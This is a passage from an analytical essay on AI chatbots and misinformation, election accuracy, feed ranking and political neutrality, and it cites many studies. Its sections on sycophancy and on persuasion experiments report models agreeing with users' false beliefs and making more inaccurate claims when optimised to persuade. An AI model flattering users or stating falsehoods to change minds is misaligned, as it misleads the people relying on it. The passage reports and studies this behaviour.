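*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent.

The scoring also affects which model ranks higher. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses at the other 40 and gets 8 right, while the second answers "I don't know" to all 40. The usual scoring puts the first ahead by 68 to 60. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the first gets 68 − 32 = 36 and the second still gets 60. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination, since a developer has little reason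 to improve on a separate test if doing so lowers its rank on widely read leaderboards.

One objection is that a penalty helps only if the model can tell a 20 per cent chance from an 80 per cent one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models lack ways of estimating what they don't know. A model that is wrongly 90 per cent sure would answer even with a penalty of 3. The paper also says that training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct, and new benchmarks would not remove that pressure. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a guess may be welcome when someone is trying to remember a film title but not when they are asking about a drug dose. Kalai's argument seems right about the incentive, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the incentive causes.

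Benchmarks have been slow to change. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight of the most widely cited, none of which gave credit for expressing uncertainty. Some newer tests do take it into account. ODI, a British data institute, measured how often 11 models declined to answer questions about government services, separately from how often they were right. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty counts towards its score. Companies can also make a product decline particular questions. Microsoft's Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the queries it failed in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

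### Popular errors and agreeable answers

A model can repeat a false claim by imitating its training text, even when it has no gap in its knowledge. Suppose 70 of every 100 documents that discuss a myth present it as true. A model that always picks the most likely continuation will repeat the myth every time, as the program in the earlier example labelled every cook a woman. Predicting the text more accurately would not help, because most of the text repeats the myth. Post-training can teach the model to answer differently, but someone first has to know that the claim is a myth.

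Text that was true when written can also become false later. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 on common voter questions from ten American states. DeepSeek's model based 20 per cent of its answers in English on past elections. The model could search the web, so the outdated information might have come from either its training text or an old web page.

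Governments can also influence the balance of training text. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when the questions were in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Corrections may work in the opposite direction. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a study by Morgan Wack and other researchers in which models rejected 93 per cent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 per cent of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, so some of this difference may come from other coverage of those claims.

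Post-training probably contributes to sycophancy, because people who rate answers may prefer the ones that support their own views. A chatbot that agrees with a user can strengthen a mistaken belief without adding any new argument. Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure of a false claim, and assumes that a chatbot would agree with 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. If it agrees, the user's odds should triple, from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises their confidence to 82 per cent. But if the chatbot actually agrees with 90 per cent of true and false claims alike, its agreement is not evidence, and the user's confidence should have stayed at 60 per cent.

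De la Fuente and colleagues asked recent models leading questions that assumed familiar false claims about elections, such as claims about rigged voting machines. In English, no model affirmed the claims more than 4 per cent of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22 per cent of the questions and Gemini to 18 per cent. Sympathy with the concern behind a claim did not count as agreement, so a chatbot could say that secure elections matter and still be scored as rejecting the claim. Each conversation contained only one question, and de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that a user who keeps arguing might get a different answer.

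A chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer under pressure. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he gets better results by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again. His request doesn't reveal which answer he wants, so a better second answer comes from checking the evidence rather than from deferring to him.

### Searching a polluted web

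Web search gives a model information newer than its training data, but also exposes it to whatever people have just posted. In June 2025 a claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact.

Some publishers seem to write mainly for machines. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. NewsGuard says the network aims to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade readers directly. Such a network is most likely to succeed on subjects that reliable sources have not covered, because a search then finds little else. Wack's research found more inaccurate answers where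 questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

NewsGuard's yearly figures suggest that search led chatbots to repeat more false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that false information appeared in 18 per cent of responses in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Over the same period, according to The Decoder, the chatbots went from refusing 31 per cent of the questions to refusing none. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent, which is much less than a doubling. The share of all questions that received an accurate answer also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. In January 2026 NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the false share at just over 28 per cent. Each audit uses new claims, so part of the change may come from the questions.

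A chatbot may cite a propaganda site without endorsing it, for example by citing a Russian outlet to explain what Russia claims. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35 per cent of their answers about foreign policy. In NPR's test, AI answers mostly cited such sites about as often as search engines linked to them. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a falsehood.

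Even with good sources, a language model can give a bad answer. A Washington University in St. Louis study, cited by NPR, found that the cited pages did not support about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that leading models judged claims poorly even with web search, but did better when researchers supplied high-quality evidence. Choosing which sources to read seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

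### Why tests of chatbots disagree

NPR ran the most favourable recent test with NewsGuard in July 2026 and published it in August. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, in the style of "did this happen?", and the other treated the falsehood as fact, as in "why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when it was Russia that had shelled it. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

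The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 per cent. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15 per cent. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries did well, but Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared.

The standard for search engines was lenient, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which could have made the average worse than Google's results. The difference is also based on only 15 narratives. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the fear that chatbots are generally worse than search engines at handling propaganda.

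The failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. About 33 answers fell between a clear debunking and a complete failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. If these answers count as failures, the chatbots' failure rate rises from 7 per cent to about 25 per cent, close to NewsGuard's figure for January.

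Full Fact's analysis, also published in August, looks much worse, with 39 major errors in five months. But it didn't report how many answers it had checked, so its error rate is unknown. Its questions were neutral but unusually hard. Many were about fake or mislabelled pictures, and reporters asked them before Full Fact published its own correction. NPR's narratives had been circulating for up to seven months, long enough for others to debunk many of them. After Full Fact's article came out, all the models that had said a fake picture of a Ryanair window was real corrected themselves, though some models repeated other errors. The two tests are compatible if chatbots are bad at checking new claims and fairly good at finding what fact-checkers have said about older ones.

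OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used an API, a connection for developers, instead of the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions included links to social media posts but not the pictures themselves. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, its models consistently debunked them. Google had already seen the list of errors, so its retest is weak evidence of how the website would have handled a new claim.

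In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published an international study of how AI assistants answer ordinary news questions. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent contained invented details or outdated information. Because the 45 per cent includes sourcing problems, it is not the share of answers that got the news wrong. EBU and BBC researchers also compared the BBC's own results with an earlier round, the nearest thing to a repeat of the study, and found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent.

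Tests about elections vary even more. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives the results of a test the non-profit commissioned, which McQue (2026) reported on for NPR shortly before the American midterms in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, collected more than 150,000 answers from seven products and scored a sample from October. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots that a company called Forum AI published in May. The table compares both tests with de la Fuente's test in June.

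| Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in general, October | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Voting procedures, October | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Voting procedures, October | Anything inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| Voting procedures in English, June | Anything inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Voting procedures in English, June | The same, or an incomplete or unclear answer | 29% |
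| Elections, May | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Elections, May | An error, bias or a poor choice of sources | 90% |

The two tests of voting procedures produced similar results when they counted the same thing, and they ranked the models similarly. In October, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. In June, 64 per cent of Claude's answers and 89 per cent of ChatGPT's were accurate and complete. An average across products can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them. Both tests relied at least partly on API access. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

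In June, the models handled leading questions better than plain questions about procedures, probably because of the topics involved. Journalists have spent years rebutting claims about rigged voting machines, while a registration deadline may appear on only a few official pages and change before the next election. Muse Spark even got the date of election day wrong twice, giving 4 November instead of 3 November. Hostile questions still affect which sources a chatbot uses. When the October test used questions based on attacks against candidates, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 per cent, and the share to partisan outlets rose.

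These error rates don't measure what people learn. An answer with one wrong detail can still leave readers better informed, but if that detail is a deadline, it can cause them to miss their chance to vote. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) suggests that even error-prone chatbots can be as useful as the searches people would otherwise do, at least for learning about political issues.

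### Worse answers in Spanish

A chatbot's errors are also a form of bias when it is less accurate for one group than for another. De la Fuente and colleagues put the same questions to the six models in English and Spanish. In English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete and 12 per cent were inaccurate or outdated, compared with 55 and 18 per cent in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, with accuracy falling by 7 percentage points for ChatGPT and by more than 20 for Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini.

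Most of the decline came from answers that were correct but left out an exception or a step, so a voter who followed one could still have their ballot rejected. In the October test, 32 per cent of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Refusing to answer would reduce the number of false statements, but Spanish speakers would still be less likely to get the information they needed.

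Only 15 per cent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish, so the models may have had less information to use, or may have lost details in translation. Either problem could occur without anyone disliking Spanish speakers. Election offices could help by publishing more in Spanish, and developers could test whether the gap then narrows. Until it does, the language of a question affects someone's chance of voting successfully, so the inaccuracy is an allocative harm.

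### Persuasive models make more false claims

A chatbot can also mislead people because someone has trained or instructed it to change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people to adopt a particular position, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using a model whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

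Instructing models to offer facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. When told to offer facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56 and 70 per cent.

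Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and had the chatbot send that reply. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The newer of two GPT-4o versions was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI may have changed many things between those versions, so the experiment with open models is better evidence of cause. Training open models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasiveness.

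Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The combined settings would therefore raise the number of false claims per conversation from about one to between six and seven.

False claims don't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, more claims went with more persuasion, but false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The falsehoods probably arise because a model asked for 25 facts in nine minutes soon runs out of those it can state reliably and starts producing inaccurate ones.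 If so, a company could remove many of them by checking each claim before the chatbot sends it, and the chatbot would become less persuasive only if this left it with fewer facts to offer.

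## How ranking by engagement affects what people see and believe

A social media feed mostly shows people posts they didn't ask for. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter's roughly 42 million daily users wrote about 400 million posts a day, and each user read only a few hundred. Software has to choose which posts to show each user, and it usually ranks them by predicted engagement.

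Critics say that feeds ranked by engagement are politically slanted, stir up hostility between parties, and spread falsehoods. Evidence for one of these charges doesn't establish the others, since a post's tone doesn't determine whether it is true. Most of the best experiments have measured slant or hostility.

### How arguing with a post promotes it

An engagement score counts what people do, whatever their reasons. Suppose 1,000 people see a post that insults one party's voters. Ten of them like it, and 30 reply to object. Another 1,000 people see a post about a new library, which gets 60 likes and 2 replies. If a reply counts as much as ten likes, the insult scores 310 and the library post scores 80, although most people who reacted to the insult disliked it. The objectors did not want this result, and the company may not have wanted it either. A false post can also score higher when people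 reply to correct it.

There is some evidence that replies on X reflect users' values less closely than likes and reposts do. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in posts. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their own values. Among Democrats, the average correlation between users' values and those in the posts was 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts, but −0.07 for replies. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of the reactions recorded, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave them far more weight than likes. The data on reactions came from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

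Suggesting accounts to users creates a feedback loop. Suppose all accounts post equally often, and a user follows 100 of them, 10 of which are run by political activists. The algorithmic feed also shows posts from other accounts, and over a few months the user follows 20 of these, half of them run by activists. Activists now run 20 of the 120 accounts, so their share of the posts from followed accounts has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. It will stay there even if the user turns the ranking off. As with patrols and loans, the system's earlier outputs have changed the data it works from, but here the change also depended on the user's own choices.

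### Amplified compared with what

A feed amplifies hostile posts if it shows more of them than another feed would, so a claim of amplification needs to name the feed used for comparison. The usual choice is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts. This is simple, but it favours people who post a lot. If a user follows ten accounts, and one posts 41 times a day while the rest post once, that account supplies 82 per cent of the feed. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) reports results from automated Twitter accounts run during the 2022 American midterm elections. Accounts that mostly followed left-leaning users had chronological feeds further to the left than those users were on average, and accounts that mostly followed right-leaning users had feeds further to the right. A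 chronological feed also includes posts from accounts that the user found through the algorithm, so using it for comparison can hide some of the algorithm's past influence.

Another baseline is a random sample of posts from the accounts a user follows. This is a better baseline than a sample of the whole platform, which would mostly contain strangers' posts about things the user doesn't care about. Epstein and colleagues came close to this with 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, by working out which posts from followed accounts were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed. Posts expressing tradition or obedience to rules were more likely to reach it, and posts expressing care for others were less likely. The values in the pool of posts matched users' own values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified correlated with users' own at −0.15.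 The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

A third baseline is what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 Twitter users judge about twenty posts each, ten from the top of their algorithmic feed and ten of the newest from accounts they followed. The algorithm's posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts ordinarily vary) more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Users valued the algorithm's posts very slightly more overall, but valued its political posts less than the chronological political posts.

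Milli and colleagues then built a new feed for each user from the ten posts that the user most wanted to see. Like the chronological feed, it contained less anger and hostility than the algorithmic feed. But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted posts by choosing the less hostile one avoided this problem. However, it had only twenty posts to choose from, so the test is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

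### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a feed can change political opinions. The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 people completed the study between July and September 2023. Before the study, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

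This created two experiments. About 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed either kept it or switched the algorithm on, and about 3,760 who had used the algorithmic feed either kept it or switched the algorithm off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who did not.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
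| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. The algorithm changed opinions on current questions, but neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the opposing party.

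A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33 and 32 per cent. The algorithm thus favoured conservative posts, although liberal posts were about twice as common in both feeds. More than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans. The mix of sources changed more. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed to 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. Researchers had already found that Twitter's ranking favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company, so the slant doesn't have to come from his wishes.

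Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people keep following the accounts they found through it. Those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. Those who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so they could not test directly whether the new accounts caused the change in opinion.

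The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. The group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large, so an effect as big as that of switching it on would almost certainly have shown up. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study and may have differed in other ways. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, had more education and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might still explain it.

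The effects were also modest and uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on the algorithmic feed moved people by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The change seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The study covered active American users in 2023, and X has since changed its ranking system.

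### Why the Meta experiments found no change

The best earlier evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effects. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

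Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* reports that replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one reduced uncivil posts by 43 per cent but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8 per cent. Two companion experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that reduced posts from like-minded sources, also left political attitudes largely unchanged.

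Most of the apparent conflict between the Meta and X results disappears because switching the algorithmic feed on changed some political attitudes on X, but switching it off changed none. Meta's participants were already using algorithmic feeds, so that experiment tested only switching them off. This doesn't show that switching the algorithm on would have changed opinions on Facebook, which had a different mix of content and a different algorithm. The results for affective polarisation didn't conflict, because the X experiment found no effect in either direction.

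A null result also rules out only effects above a certain size. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) notes that Meta's experiments could exclude effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, while polarisation in the United States had grown by 1.1 standard deviations over forty years. The experiments changed each participant's feed for a few weeks before the survey and did not change the feeds of friends and relatives. Cunningham guesses roughly that the total effect of social media might be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. An effect of 0.03 would then become 0.3 to 0.6, which could be half of the growth. But he doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarisation was rising for 20 years before social media existed and has not risen similarly in other countries.

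Meta also changed its algorithm during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible, and that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole fall, and if the two studies' measures are comparable, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the algorithm's advantage in ordinary times may have been much smaller than the experiment found.

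### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. During the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The changes lasted a week, after three days with unaltered feeds, and 1,256 people completed the study.

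Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. But both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Participants also reported less anger while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

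This experiment gives better evidence about hostility than the X and Meta experiments because its treatment was much more precise. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in the group assigned to see fewer of them. Engagement did not fall significantly, which suggests that a platform could demote such posts without losing much engagement, though a larger study might find a small loss.

Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore spread hostility partly by showing people more political posts. About 32 per cent of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile. If ranking raised the political share to 40 per cent, hostile political posts would rise from 10.6 to 13.2 per cent of the feed, even if the algorithm treated all political posts alike. This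 can't be the whole explanation, because Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm selected angrier posts even among political ones.

### How much falsehood people see

Falsehood is harder to measure because someone has to check the claims. Researchers often count links to unreliable websites or posts about known rumours, and these two measures can give opposite results. Duskin and colleagues had 18 automated accounts log in to Twitter twice a day during November 2022 and recorded the first 50 posts in each feed.

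| Accounts followed | Feed | Sessions with an election rumour | Unreliable links as a share of all posts | Unreliable links as a share of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning | Chronological | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Mostly left-leaning | Algorithmic | 0.4% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Mixed | Chronological | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Mixed | Algorithmic | 6.0% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Mostly right-leaning | Chronological | 14.2% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
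| Mostly right-leaning | Algorithmic | 28.3% | 0.7% | 29.3% |

For accounts with right-leaning networks, the algorithm doubled the share of sessions that contained a rumour but removed nearly nine-tenths of the unreliable links. It showed far fewer links overall, so a study that counted only links would have missed the rumours. Sessions with a rumour became rarer for accounts with left-leaning networks and more common for those with mixed networks, but neither change was statistically significant. Only five accounts had right-leaning networks. None of the 18 accounts in the experiment liked or replied to anything, so it did not capture the feedback between what users engage with and what the algorithm shows them. The rumour count could also include posts that discussed a rumour without endorsing it.

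Whom an account followed affected its exposure more than which feed it used. This fits the argument of *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that, contrary to common belief, average exposure to false content is low and algorithms are not largely responsible for it. It concludes that a narrow fringe of users accounts for most of the exposure. An average can hide this concentration. Suppose 1,000 people each see 100 posts a day, and 1 per cent of all the posts are false. If ten people see 800 of the 1,000 false posts, they see 80 each, and everyone else sees one about every five days.

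Meta's data support the first part of this, since untrustworthy sources supplied only 2.6 per cent of what participants saw on Facebook. Research on YouTube also suggests that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through recommendations. The claim about algorithms is less secure because, as Bagchi and colleagues point out, Budak and colleagues relied partly on the Meta experiment, which took place while the emergency measures were in force.

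Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, dispute the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no effect on behaviour. Rarity alone is weak reassurance. If 1 per cent of a platform's 100 million users see false posts all day, that is a million people, and a few of them could do serious harm. Budak and colleagues recognise this risk, and their recommendations in Reissman's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* include measuring exposure and mobilisation among extremist fringes.

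The dispute about causes is harder to settle. *Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on Ecker's paper, accepts that false stories shape people's beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But it argues that people accept these stories because they already distrust institutions, and that the stories may not be why they refuse vaccines. If so, removing false posts from a distrustful person's feed might change the reason they give for refusing a vaccine, but they would still refuse it. Meta's experiment with reshared posts offers some support, because it cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent without detectably changing political attitudes. But the experiment measured average effects among consenting users, so it could easily have missed a large effect on the few people who see most of the falsehoods.

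## Whether a chatbot can be politically neutral

A feed selects from posts that people have written, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so its maker can't blame other users for a political slant in them. OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction, and the US government has told its agencies to buy only neutral language models. But people who want a neutral chatbot may want it to refuse to take sides, give each side equal space, match the spread of public opinion, or report the evidence whichever side it supports. Aim-relative neutrality doesn't help to choose among these, because people disagree about what a chatbot's aim should be when it discusses politics.

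### A question of fact and a question of values

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether human activity is causing climate change, and then whether the state should execute murderers. Scientists have settled the first question, but people can dispute the second even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the public would say yes to the first and 55 per cent to the second.

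| Kind of neutrality | Answer about the climate | Answer about the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take sides | None | None |
| Equal space | Half for yes, half for no | Half for, half against |
| Matching public opinion | 70% for yes, 30% for no | 55% for, 45% against |
| Reporting the evidence | Yes | Findings on deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, but no verdict |

Only following the evidence produces a good answer about the climate. A refusal withholds a well-established fact, and equal space makes the science look evenly divided. Matching public opinion also misleads, and the answer would change depending on which country's public the developer chose. For the death penalty, evidence is not enough. Someone who knew exactly how many murders executions prevent, and how many innocent people they kill, would still have to decide whether the state may kill at all, so giving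 each side equal space seems fairer here.

Giving each side equal space requires somebody to decide which views count as sides. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the Washington Post asked chatbots whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Google's Gemini presented both sides, while no other model offered an argument for conquest. Both responses involve a political choice about whether to treat wars of conquest as open to debate.

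One compromise is to report the evidence on factual questions and give equal space to competing views on questions of value. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be accurate on any topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This seems the most sensible available policy, but many questions involve both facts and values. A user who asks about raising the minimum wage needs evidence about jobs and pay, as well as different views on how to weigh them. Developers must also decide when a factual question is settled, and political parties often disagree about that.

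### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their theoretical argument is roughly this:

1. The ideal of neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility, so it favours some viewpoints.
2. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too.
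3. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it favours the stronger side.
4. Nobody can fully establish that an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and other people's intentions are hidden.
5. So true political neutrality is impossible.

They add that neutrality is not currently technically possible. Training data and human ratings contain biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer.

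The premises support a weaker conclusion. The first shows that a neutral chatbot can't be neutral about tolerance itself, but it could still be neutral between two parties that both accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues similarly grant that neutrality based on specific values may be possible. The second premise counts against a chatbot that always recommends the moderate policy, but not against one that describes several policies and recommends none. The third is about effects, but most people would call a referee who applies the rules equally neutral, even though the stronger team will usually win. The fourth is about proof, but a chatbot could be neutral even if no one could prove it, just as a coin can be fair even though no number of tosses could prove it.

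A better reason to think complete neutrality is impossible is that the four standards conflict. On climate change, for example, no answer can both give the two sides equal space and report that one of them is wrong. A chatbot can still be neutral in more limited ways, such as by giving Democrats and Republicans equally good help with a speech.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

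| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | It may withhold something useful, such as what a person's rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | Quoting the current education budget may seem to endorse it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
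| Output transparency | A label warns that an answer is slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and both sides alike | It can't tailor its advice |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different slants | Most current systems lean the same way |

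The different kinds of neutrality can't all be approximations of one ideal. Uniform neutrality would give a socialist and a conservative the same answer about taxes, while reflective neutrality would give each an answer that fits their own views. Moving towards one means moving away from the other, so a developer who promises to be "as neutral as possible" still has to say which kind they mean.

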